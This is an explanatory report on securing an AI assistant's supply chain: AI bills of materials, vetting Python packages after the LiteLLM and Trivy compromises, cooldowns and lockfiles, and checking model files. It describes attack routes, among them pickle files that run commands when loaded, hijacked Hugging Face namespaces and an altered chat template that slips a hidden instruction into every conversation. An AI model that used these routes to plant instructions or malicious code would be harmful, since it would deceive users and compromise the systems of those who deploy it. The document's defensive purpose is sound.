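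The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation. The Institute for Security and Technology says this must cover the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets and testing, but the Act doesn't specifically require an AI bill of materials. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A chat assistant that explains error codes is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

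No general US federal law requires companies to produce an SBOM, let alone one for AI. CISA says its minimum elements don't create new requirements. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide rule that required software suppliers to attest to secure development practices. Each federal agency now decides what to ask of its suppliers, and may ask for an SBOM. Medical devices are an exception. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to include an SBOM when they apply for approval.

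### A proposal for a smaller list

The Institute for Security and Technology would like the US to move towards a requirement. Its June 2026 memo is by Nick Leiserson and Allan Friedman. Friedman led work on SBOMs at the Commerce Department and CISA. They argue that the G7 list can't serve as a baseline because it is explicitly optional, it was developed without broad public participation, and some of its elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in completely differently.

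The complaint about vague elements is convincing, but the one about optional elements is less so, because CISA's general list is also optional and software companies still treat it as a reference point.

The memo suggests 21 fields, 12 for datasets and nine for models, as a starting point for discussion. A supplier can usually give a model's name, version, digest and licence, but may not know how a dataset was cleaned before receiving it. A dataset assembled from many countries may have no meaningful country of origin. The memo puts these harder fields in a separate group that needs more work before companies can standardise them.

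The Institute for Security and Technology offers lawmakers two sets of model language. One gives an official 540 days to settle the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials with help from industry, academics and civil society. Within another 180 days, the government would start requiring one in its contracts for AI systems, so the whole process could take nearly two years.

The other set could take effect sooner. It requires a contractor to keep an inventory of its software, models, datasets, tools and services, in enough detail to assess new risks promptly, but not to hand the inventory over. Customers therefore have to take the contractor's word that the inventory exists and is good enough. The memo acknowledges this weakness and recommends pursuing both approaches together, so that early experience with internal inventories can shape the eventual standard.

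### Generating the entries

Few teams will write these entries by hand. The OWASP generator takes the name of a Hugging Face model, collects what it can from the model's page and configuration files, and writes a CycloneDX document. ALOHA, an academic tool, works similarly. Its developers tested it on 312 models and reported that missing metadata and inconsistent model cards limited the results. These tools can record only the training data that a model's publisher has disclosed.

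*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that draws on more sources. It reads records from MLflow, a program that logs settings and results while a model trains, and gets other information from GitHub, Hugging Face and the data-science site Kaggle. It uses a language model to write the descriptive fields from source code and documentation. The output is in SPDX 3.0.

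The researchers added MLflow to eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields that AIGen produced. They judged 59% perfect and another 32% good, with only minor details missing. The settings and scores that came straight from MLflow were consistently perfect. The language model did worse, sometimes inventing details and often failing to describe a model's limitations because the files didn't mention them. To keep proprietary code private, Pepe and colleagues used a small model that runs on local hardware. A stronger model might summarise the files better, but it would still have no evidence about limitations that nobody had written down.

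If a field needs to be exact, it is therefore better to record it as the event happens than to reconstruct it later. AIBoMGen does this during training and signs the result. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, record a model's state before it loads, while it runs and after it finishes. Their software detects libraries that a program loads only while running, and uses digests to link the program's results to the inventory.

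The reported 63% reduction in manual oversight comes from a controlled test of a single workflow, which used a conventional statistical model to predict cancer outcomes. The figure may not hold for a chat assistant with several language models.

Recording also requires control over the process. The assistant's team can log everything about the adapter because it trains the adapter itself. But Example Lab had already trained the base model when the team found it, so the team has to rely on documentation for that entry.

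### How complete the entries are

The largest test of documentation-based entries so far is from July 2026. For Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, the starting point was a snapshot of 2,942,466 public models. They kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran OWASP's generator on each. They then used the generator's own scoring system, which gives a document up to 100 points in five categories. The score for category i is

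Sᵢ = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × Wᵢ,

where Wᵢ is the category's weight. The final score is the sum of the five category scores multiplied by a penalty factor P. A document with two or three critical fields missing loses 10%, and one with four or more missing loses 20%. A document with at least five less critical but still "important" fields missing loses 5%.

The average final score was 54.31. The category averages show where the points went.

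| Category | Weight | Average coverage | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100.00% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |

The points add up to 57.0 before penalties. Dividing 54.31 by 57.0 gives an average penalty factor of about 0.95, which would be expected if nearly every document lost 5% for missing important fields and hardly any lost more. Penalties therefore account for less than three of the 46 missing points, while the model card alone accounts for 24.

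Licences appeared in 73.1% of the documents, datasets in 39.4%, technical limitations in 16.7% and safety assessments in 9.8%. The figure for datasets is much higher than the 7.1% in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, probably in large part because that study included models that hardly anyone downloads. Models with one kind of documentation also tended to have other kinds. Limitations appeared for 49% of the models that had both a linked research paper and a listed dataset, but for only 7% of those with neither.

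The generator may have caused some of the gaps. Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were missing from every document, although many publishers do write about intended use. Several of the empty fields, such as autonomyType and standardCompliance, have names from SPDX's AI profile, while the generator writes CycloneDX, so it may have had no way to fill them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods could have influenced which fields appeared. The 19.51% therefore reflects both the publishers and the tool, and publishers alone would probably score somewhat higher.

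### A well-formed file and a true one

The perfect score for required fields reveals almost nothing about the models, because the generator can fill in all four fields without any information about the model. The fields are the name of the format, the version of the format, a serial number and the version number of the document. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* makes only the first two compulsory, and the first must always be "CycloneDX". The researchers also discarded files that they couldn't parse, so badly formed documents were unlikely to lower the average.

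The description field was present in 99.99% of the documents, but only 211 of the 97,940 had a meaningful description. The rest contained placeholder text, which a program that only checks for empty fields would count as complete.

Even a specific, plausible value can be wrong. OWASP's sample entry for Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba, gives its training approach as "supervised", meaning it learned from labelled examples. But the same entry describes a model trained on web pages, books and code, which normally counts as self-supervised under the guide's own definitions. A validator would accept either value because both are on the list of permitted ones. It would also accept the wrong parent model or a licence that the publisher had no right to grant.

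The completeness score is also limited for tracing dependencies, because none of the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted covers the parent model or the digest of the weights. A document could score well and still be useless for finding out whether a backdoored ancestor affects the assistant. The team would do better to check a few important fields by hand than to aim for a high score. These checks would confirm that the digest matches the file, the licence matches the publisher's page, and the listed parent exists.

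### Cost, staleness and secrets

Companies object to these inventories partly because of the work involved. The Institute for Security and Technology shares some of this concern, warning that without an agreed minimum, companies could spend money collecting data that does little to manage risk, or have to present the same information differently to each customer. It proposes starting with a short common list and letting tool makers automate it. Loungou (2026), in *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare for the EU*, announced a set of free tools from an EU-funded project that helps smaller firms identify components, deal with vulnerabilities and prepare compliance documents.

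Even when the software is free, staff need time to track down missing information, and there is little good evidence on how much. For a system as small as the assistant, a sensible compromise is to record names, versions, digests and relationships first, and energy use later. The team needs those first four fields to find affected systems after an attack, and most of them can come from the build.

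Writing an inventory is worthwhile only if somebody uses it. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026), an interview with Friedman, discusses why knowing what is inside software is only the beginning. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group similarly says that an SBOM for AI isn't sufficient by itself and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

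Another objection is that inventories go out of date. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every version of the software, which works well for the assistant's libraries because they change only when the team rebuilds. But the document index can change overnight without a build, so the team should also update the inventory whenever someone refreshes the index or replaces a model. For datasets that change constantly, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests a time-stamped release identifier instead of a conventional version number.

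Hosted services are harder to inventory because their operators may change them frequently. CISA points out that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both the operator and the customer, and suggests that customers could instead request snapshots through an automated interface. If the provider offered snapshots, one would help with the fallback model, but it could be out of date by the next customer question. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that an AI bill of materials can show what a system is built from but can't fully capture its behaviour at a particular moment.

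Suppliers also worry that a complete inventory could help a competitor copy a product or show an attacker which old libraries to target. Sharing it confidentially addresses much of this concern, and CISA allows access controls as long as they don't keep the information from people authorised to have it. A customer with a narrow concern may not need the inventory. For example, if a European company wants to avoid models trained on data collected without privacy protections, the supplier can certify that its model wasn't, or pay an outside assessor to check, without listing every dataset.

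Training data is the hardest item to document. Many of the largest AI developers treat it as a trade secret, so, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, information about its origin will often be missing for the most widely used models. The memo proposes keeping the training data field anyway and having suppliers mark the gap explicitly, in the hope that customers who see it often enough will start to demand more. That may work for a large government buyer, but a kitchen-appliance company has little leverage over the provider of its fallback model. Its entry for that model will probably contain a name, a version label, a date and many fields marked unknown.

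## Checking software packages before they enter a build

An inventory records what the assistant contains, but it can't keep a malicious package out. To do that, the team needs to check each package before it runs, while the build can still be stopped. The checks start with the package's name and source, then cover its digest, age, known flaws and code. The last safeguard limits what the package can reach during installation. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM is a useful test of all these measures because investigators have documented it well and LiteLLM does the same job as the assistant's gateway library.

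### The LiteLLM compromise

The attack began with the security scanner Trivy. According to Aqua Security (2026), the company that maintains Trivy, attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow in late February and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. On 19 March the attackers used them to publish a malicious release, version 0.69.4, which was online for about three hours according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The attackers also changed 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, so that existing version numbers pointed to code that stole credentials.

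LiteLLM's release pipeline also ran Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses. The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a version. All its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets intended for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a compromised Trivy read the credentials during a scan and sent them to the attackers.

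The exact route is still uncertain. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that the pipeline downloaded the malicious version through an ordinary `apt-get install` command, which always fetches the newest release. But Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined logs from that job and found that the command installed a clean version, 0.69.3, in every run sampled between 19 and 24 March. A developer or another job may have downloaded the malicious version from GitHub or as a container image. Whatever the route, the scanning job could access more than 230 secrets, including database addresses and keys for dozens of model providers.

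At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Both stole passwords and access keys. In 1.82.7 the malicious code ran only if a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server, but 1.82.8 included a file that Python executes whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough.

A researcher posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. An hour later the attackers closed it, using a maintainer's account they controlled. Bots then buried it in comments such as "Thanks, that helped!" Boost Security counted 293 of these among 334 comments. A team that suspects a package should therefore look for news outside the project's own page.

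### How many installations took the bad versions

According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the two versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times, and PyPI quarantined them, blocking further downloads, 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes. In *LiteLLM Hack*, a separate analysis of PyPI's download logs, FutureSearch counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes and puts the quarantine at 11:25.

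PyPI's figures are more credible. PyPI runs the registry, and it puts the first user report at about 11:58, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is consistent with the public warning ten minutes earlier. A quarantine at 11:25 would have come before any public warning.

PyPI also used the downloads to estimate how many people install LiteLLM without pinning it. Normally there are 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. During the attack,

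119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 783 downloads a minute, and

783 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%.

So nearly half of all installs were taking whatever version was newest. The estimate assumes that demand on a Tuesday was close to the weekly average. It rises to 53% if there were 15 million weekly installs and falls to 39% if there were 20 million. The number of victims is harder to estimate, because one build server can download the same package many times a day and version 1.82.7 did nothing in programs that never used the proxy.

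Some victims hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM. SOCRadar lists DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among the popular AI tools that could install it as a transitive dependency. SOCRadar also reports an August 2026 analysis that describes the LiteLLM releases as the last stage of a five-day campaign that began with Trivy and exposed more than 2,500 organisations.

### Names and sources

A package manager finds the file to download by matching a name. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a package whose name looks like a popular one, so the team should require a second person to approve any new name in the manifest. The reviewer can compare the name with the one in the project's own documentation and check how old the package is and who publishes it. This takes a few minutes for each new dependency, and most changes to the assistant won't add any.

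In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker uploads a package to a public registry under the exact name of a package in a company's private registry, and the package manager selects the attacker's package.

This happened to the machine-learning framework PyTorch in December 2022. Its nightly test builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and for about five days pip installed that one instead. It stole files, including private keys, from users' machines. PyTorch renamed its package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

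The team can prevent this by tying each package name to a single registry, or by making its private registry the build server's only source. Neither rule would have stopped the LiteLLM attack, because the malicious releases had the right name and came from the right registry.

### Package names invented by coding models

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, a developer who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term "slopsquatting" for this attack to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

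In the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with models from 2023 and 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names and open models 21.7%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The rates were between 3.6% and 5.0%, and DeepSeek's open model was in line with the commercial ones. All five models had higher rates in Python than in JavaScript.

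Python imports are difficult to check partly because a package can be installed under one name and imported under another. The statement `import yaml`, for example, needs the package PyYAML. The first versions of Churilov's study counted some correct import statements as inventions. A recount in November 2026 checked every name against the live registries, which fixed this and other errors and lowered each model's invention rate by about a fifth.

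Even the corrected figures may not apply to the coding agents that developers use now. The five tested models came out between October 2025 and March 2026, and newer ones have followed. The test also didn't let the five models search a registry before answering. The old questions could have appeared in their training data, which would make the measured rates too low.

Attackers can save effort by choosing names that several models invent. Churilov found 104 names that all five models in the study invented, and 54 of those differed by one character from a real package's name. But of the 2,282 invented names in the study, people registered only 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware that the registries had since removed.

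Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months. Names on the list were no more likely to be registered than comparable names that stayed private, but the groups were too small to detect any rise smaller than one from 1% to about 10%.

Checking that a package exists in the registry catches invented names that nobody has registered, but it misses the dangerous ones, which an attacker has already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that extracts package names from the model's code, matches import names to package names and uses a classifier to judge each package's metadata. If a name looks invented, the agent queries the model again with more randomness, and after several failures it switches to another model. The assistant's team could get much of the same protection from its approval rule, provided the rule also applies to code written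 by agents.

### Lockfiles and digests

After approving a package, the team records its exact version and digest in the lockfile, and each build checks the download against them. Suppose the assistant's lockfile listed LiteLLM 1.82.6. A build at 11:00 on 24 March would have installed that version rather than a newer release. If attackers had replaced the 1.82.6 file, the digests wouldn't have matched and the build would have failed.

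Not every list of versions is a lockfile in this sense. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common way to save a list of installed Python packages, records versions without digests. PyPI instead recommends `uv lock`, `pipenv`, or `pip-compile` with its option for generating hashes.

A manifest without a lockfile gives much weaker protection. FutureSearch looked up the 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM and checked which versions their manifests allowed at the time of the attack.

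| Versions of LiteLLM allowed | Packages | Accepted the malicious releases? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 283 | Yes |
| Any above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| A range that excluded them | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

In total, 88% accepted them. Many of these packages may have had lockfiles, but as FutureSearch points out, a library's lockfile protects only the library's own builds. Anyone who installs the library gets the newest versions that its manifest allows. The team therefore needs a lockfile that covers all of the assistant's transitive dependencies.

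The team also has to pin tools that its package manager doesn't install, such as the scanner. LiteLLM's repaired pipeline downloads Trivy 0.69.3 by version number, but the commands that Korolevski and Polkovnychenko quote don't check the file's digest, so they would accept a different file at the same address. A version number is even less reliable for GitHub add-ons because the publisher can move the tag to other code, as the attackers did with trivy-action. The team should pin add-ons by commit hash, as it does with the base model.

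Pinning a version in a lockfile doesn't make that version safe. If a developer had refreshed the assistant's lockfile at noon on 24 March, it would have recorded the digest of 1.82.8, and the malware would then have passed the digest check. Reviewing code before pinning its dependencies is also risky. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless script named a dependency without a version. The script could pass review, and an attacker could later publish a malicious version of the dependency without changing the script.

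The main drawback of pinning is that improvements are no longer installed automatically. After the attack, FutureSearch became wary of new LiteLLM releases and usually stayed a version or two behind. In one deployment this left its billing software with a bug that the LiteLLM project had fixed three weeks earlier.

### Cooldowns

A lockfile has to change sometimes, and a cooldown makes those changes safer by blocking releases below a certain age. With a three-day cooldown, the assistant's build could not have installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 before 10:39 on 27 March, more than 69 hours after PyPI quarantined it. The same cooldown applied to Trivy would have blocked version 0.69.4, which was online for three hours.

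A cooldown on new releases works because people usually find malware in popular packages quickly. The developer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks, and in eight of them the attackers had less than a week before someone detected the malware. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviewed 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Datadog Security Labs estimates that even a one-day cooldown would have stopped the spread of the malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript package, in March 2026.

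Both reviews include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they probably make cooldowns look better than they are. GitHub acknowledges that a delay does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux, went undetected for about five weeks in 2024, so a one-week cooldown would have let it through.

Cooldowns were rare until recently. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 had adopted its cooldown option, usually with a seven-day delay, and none had abandoned it completely. Many had added it only because another tool warned them that it was missing, which suggests that defaults affect adoption more than persuasion does.

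Since July, GitHub's Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing an ordinary update (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Nesbitt (*package managers need to cool down*, 2026) found that the main Python and JavaScript package managers now support cooldowns too, but found no sign of plans to add them to Maven or Gradle, which Java developers use.

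The team needs to set a cooldown in its package manager as well as in Dependabot. Dependabot's cooldown affects only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who types `pip install litellm` on a laptop would still get the newest release. PyPI suggests setting the delay once for the whole machine. In pip this takes one line, `uploaded-prior-to = P3D`, where P3D means three days.

A release's age can be hard to measure. Nesbitt notes that for GitHub add-ons, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying commit, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown. The length of the cooldown also matters. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates to its extensions by two hours, half an hour less than PyPI took to quarantine LiteLLM.

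### When a fix can't wait

Suppose the assistant's HTTP library has a flaw that lets attackers take over the server, and its maintainers release a fix. A three-day cooldown would leave the assistant vulnerable for three days after the release. Publishing the fix can increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. For this reason, LiteLLM shares fixes for its most severe flaws privately before making them public.

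Most tools deal with this by exempting security updates. Dependabot compares the project's current versions with published advisories. If a version has a known flaw, Dependabot immediately proposes the fixed one, regardless of the cooldown. Elixir's package manager lifts its cooldown in this case too. Rust's package manager is testing a different approach, in which a developer requests one exact new version and the lockfile records the choice, so nobody has to maintain a list of exceptions.

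The exemption depends on an advisory, so a fix that maintainers release without one will wait like any other update. Attackers could also file a false advisory to rush their malware through. In the reader comments on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026), one person pointed out that anyone can request a vulnerability number. Another replied that a malicious release with a security notice attached would draw the attention its author wants to avoid. The second argument seems stronger for popular packages, where many people read the advisories, than for obscure ones.

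Readers also disagreed about how often speed matters. A public website with a flaw that a worm can exploit may need a fix within minutes, while a flaw in a feature outsiders can't reach can usually wait a week. Because the assistant accepts messages from strangers, its team should review fixes for the gateway and HTTP libraries and install them by exact version on the day they appear. It can leave the cooldown on for everything else.

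### Letting others install first

Paterson (2026) argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns work only because people who don't use them install new releases first and get hacked. On this view, if everyone waited three days, nobody would discover the malware in that time and the delay would be useless.

Brockmeier reports that Woodruff replied that security companies scan new releases and have a financial incentive to find malware before their competitors do. They can detect it without being victims. He also doubts that everyone will ever wait.

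The March attacks support both sides. PyPI automatically quarantined a malicious release of another package, telnyx, after reports from trusted researchers. But for LiteLLM, it received 13 reports from worried users, and a FutureSearch engineer was the first to flag the release. FutureSearch says the attack became visible because of a bug that made the malicious file keep starting new copies of Python, each of which ran the file again. More careful malware might have survived longer, and if everyone had waited to install new releases, the scanning companies would have had to find it without users' help.

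Paterson proposes instead that the registry hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release during that time, and the real maintainers would get a notice of any upload they hadn't made. Every user would benefit without changing any settings. Debian already holds new packages for two to ten days before moving them from its unstable to its testing branch, and gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers a 48-hour delay.

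Woodruff agrees that such queues would be better but thinks it would be hard to take instant publishing away from developers who are used to it. A queue would also need an exemption for urgent fixes, and a developer who maintains several connected libraries might have to wait for each in turn. PyPI hasn't announced plans for a queue. Until a registry introduces one, a team that gives up its cooldown becomes another potential victim and does little to protect other teams.

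### Known vulnerabilities

A package with the right name, a matching digest and years of history can still contain a serious vulnerability. A scanner finds known vulnerabilities by looking up the lockfile's packages in databases such as OSV and the GitHub Advisory Database. The team can configure the build to stop if a vulnerability is severe and a fixed version of the package exists.

The databases also list malicious packages. GitHub published more than 6,500 advisories about malicious JavaScript packages in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day. The check therefore helps catch package names that have hosted malware before, including those that coding models still recommend.

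Matching packages against advisories is of little use during an attack, because somebody has to write the advisory first. GitHub's advisory on Trivy is dated 24 March, five days after the malicious release, and by then the attackers had published the malicious LiteLLM versions. Matching is more useful afterwards, when the team can search its old lockfiles and images for the versions in the advisory. A match with LiteLLM 1.82.8 would mean replacing every password and key on the machine, because stolen credentials still work after the package is removed.

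The check takes little effort to run, but its results create work. A build that passed on Monday can fail on Tuesday with no change to the code, because someone published an advisory overnight. Many matches will also concern functions that the assistant never calls. If the team stops the build for every match, developers will soon look for ways to switch the scanner off.

### Scanning for malicious code

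Some scanners look for malware that isn't in any database yet. They may search a package's code for suspicious combinations of actions, such as collecting passwords and contacting an unfamiliar server, or run the package in an isolated environment and monitor what it does. Many now use a language model to assess the result.

Reported accuracy can be high. *SecurityAI*, described in *MOLOT System Card* (2026), achieved 99% precision on 5,115 JavaScript packages, so 99% of the packages it flagged were malicious. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious packages caught, was 97%. Together, these figures imply that it caught about 95% of the malicious packages.

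A much larger share of a scanner's alarms would be false in a real build than in a typical test set, because malware is far rarer in real builds. Suppose one in every 1,000 releases is malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 releases, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so about 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites several studies in which both older detectors and language models raised many false alarms. Language models can also give different answers about the same package.

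A scanner that uses a language model can analyse a package correctly and still misclassify it. *PyFEX* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged 222 packages on PyPI, with a total of 91,648 downloads. In eight of the ten false positives its developers investigated, the model had analysed the package's behaviour correctly but given "malicious" as its final answer. The scanner also missed some password-guessing tools, apparently because the model classified them as security testing software.

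A small team probably shouldn't try to scan every release itself. PyPI alone gets 700 to 800 new projects a day, and outside researchers already scan them and report what they find. The cooldown lets the team benefit from that work without repeating it. The team's own scanner is more useful for the few packages that change in each update, because someone has time to read those alarms.

### Installing without secrets or network access

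The earlier checks will sometimes miss a malicious package, so the team should also limit what packages can do during the build. LiteLLM's scanning job only needed to read files and report problems, but it also had access to credentials for publishing to PyPI. Without those credentials, the attackers would have gained much less from a compromised scanner.

After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff began dividing the pipeline into four isolated environments, for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. They also began replacing permanent publishing tokens with PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which issues short-lived credentials to a specific build workflow, so a stolen token soon stops working. These measures make such thefts harder but can't rule out another compromise, and in October 2026 LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious release.

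For the assistant, the safest arrangement has two stages. The first downloads the packages and checks their digests, with network access but without running any of their code. The second installs them on a machine with no secrets and no internet connection. If LiteLLM 1.82.8 had reached the second stage, its code would have run when Python started, but it would have found no company credentials and been unable to send anything to the attackers.

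Turning off installation scripts is easier, and GitHub recommends doing so where possible. That wouldn't have stopped the malicious file in version 1.82.8, because it wasn't an installation script.

Even if the build is isolated, the malware would still be in the finished image, and production servers need real passwords and a connection to the fallback model. The team can limit the damage in production by allowing connections only to the addresses that the assistant needs, which wouldn't include the server that received LiteLLM users' stolen data.

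Setting this up takes more effort than any of the other checks. Some packages download extra files or compile code during installation, so they fail without a network unless someone fetches those files in advance. Separate environments also make builds slower and harder to debug. A team that can't do all of it should start by removing secrets from the steps that install packages and run scanners, since that usually requires changing only the pipeline's settings.

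## Checking model files before they are loaded

The checks on packages cover the gateway library and the rest of the assistant's ordinary code, but not the base model, the embedding model or the adapter. A model file can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads it, or weights trained to make the model misbehave. The team can deal with the code fairly reliably by pinning the model, choosing a format that holds only data, refusing unreviewed code, scanning what remains and loading it in isolation. Checks for bad weights are much less mature.

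### How loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch uses it to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out one by one. For a harmless model, they might go like this:

1. Import the PyTorch function that rebuilds a table of numbers.
2. Put the function's arguments, such as the table's dimensions, on a temporary stack.
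3. Call the function with those arguments and attach the result to the model.
4. Repeat for the next table.

By default, pickle places almost no limit on which functions a file can import. An attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands, and those commands run as the file loads, before anyone uses the model. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the machine. An earlier study it cites found that the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year.

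Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. Each file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of every table of numbers in the file. The rest of the file contains the numbers, which the loader copies into memory without having to call any function named in the file.

### When a model's name changes hands

Before checking any files, the team has to specify exactly which files it means. Hugging Face identifies a model by an account name and a model name, as in examplelab/chat-8b. If Example Lab deletes its account, anyone can register the account name and upload a different model as chat-8b. Programs that still request examplelab/chat-8b could then download the replacement.

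Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, tested this on the cloud platforms Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered an abandoned name for each platform and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their own server. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. On Vertex AI they reached a container with limited access, but on Azure they obtained permissions that gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They also found thousands of open-source repositories that refer to models by names an attacker could register.

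A company takeover can make the problem harder to notice. Suppose another firm buys Example Lab, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so the assistant's build keeps working and nobody updates the code. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect stops and the build downloads the attacker's model without interruption.

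After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose authors had disappeared. The team can protect itself on any platform by giving the model's commit hash in the `revision` setting when downloading it. The attacker's repository won't have different files under that hash, so the download and the build fail. The team can avoid the failed build by keeping a copy of the model in its private registry and checking the copy's digest.

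### How much pickle is left

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

The drop is smaller than it looks because the later study left out older repositories, where pickle is more common. It also checked whether doubtful files were pickle, while the earlier one relied on file extensions. Still, new models seem to use pickle less often. Those that still use it include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of them has 7.2 million downloads a month.

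Many repositories offer the same weights in both formats, often because the publisher added safetensors and left the pickle file for older software. The team should download only the safetensors files. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the setting `use_safetensors=True` makes loading fail if there is no safetensors version, so the library can't fall back on pickle.

### Code outside the weights

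Some models have designs too new for the standard libraries, so their publishers include Python files that build the model. The model's configuration file points to this code, and Transformers runs it only if the developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Developers often copy that setting from a model's instructions without reading the code it allows to run. The assistant's team should leave the setting off. If the team needs such a model, it should review the Python files as it would any other outside code and keep its own copy. The configuration can also refer to code in a different repository, in which case pinning the weights doesn't pin the code.

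Other formats can also contain code. Models saved with the Keras framework can include Lambda layers, which contain Python functions written by the model's author. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that two of Hugging Face's scanners also flagged harmless Lambda layers. Hugging Face displays the most severe label from any of its scanners, so a false alarm from one scanner is enough to mark a file as unsafe.

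A less obvious risk is the chat template, a program that combines the system's instructions and the customer's messages into the single text that the model reads. An attacker who altered the base model's template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, such as one to recommend a particular repair firm. The weights' digests would still match, because the weights would not have changed. Templates are usually short enough to read in a few minutes, so the team should read this one, record its digest and check the template against it whenever the team updates the model.

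### What scanners catch

A pickle scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and checks which functions they import. Some scanners have a list of forbidden functions, which is never complete because Python and its libraries contain too many functions for anyone to identify every dangerous one. Others have a list of permitted functions and flag everything else, including many functions that harmless models need.

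Qin and colleagues compared three established scanners with their own, called DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | How it decides | Files it could analyse | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
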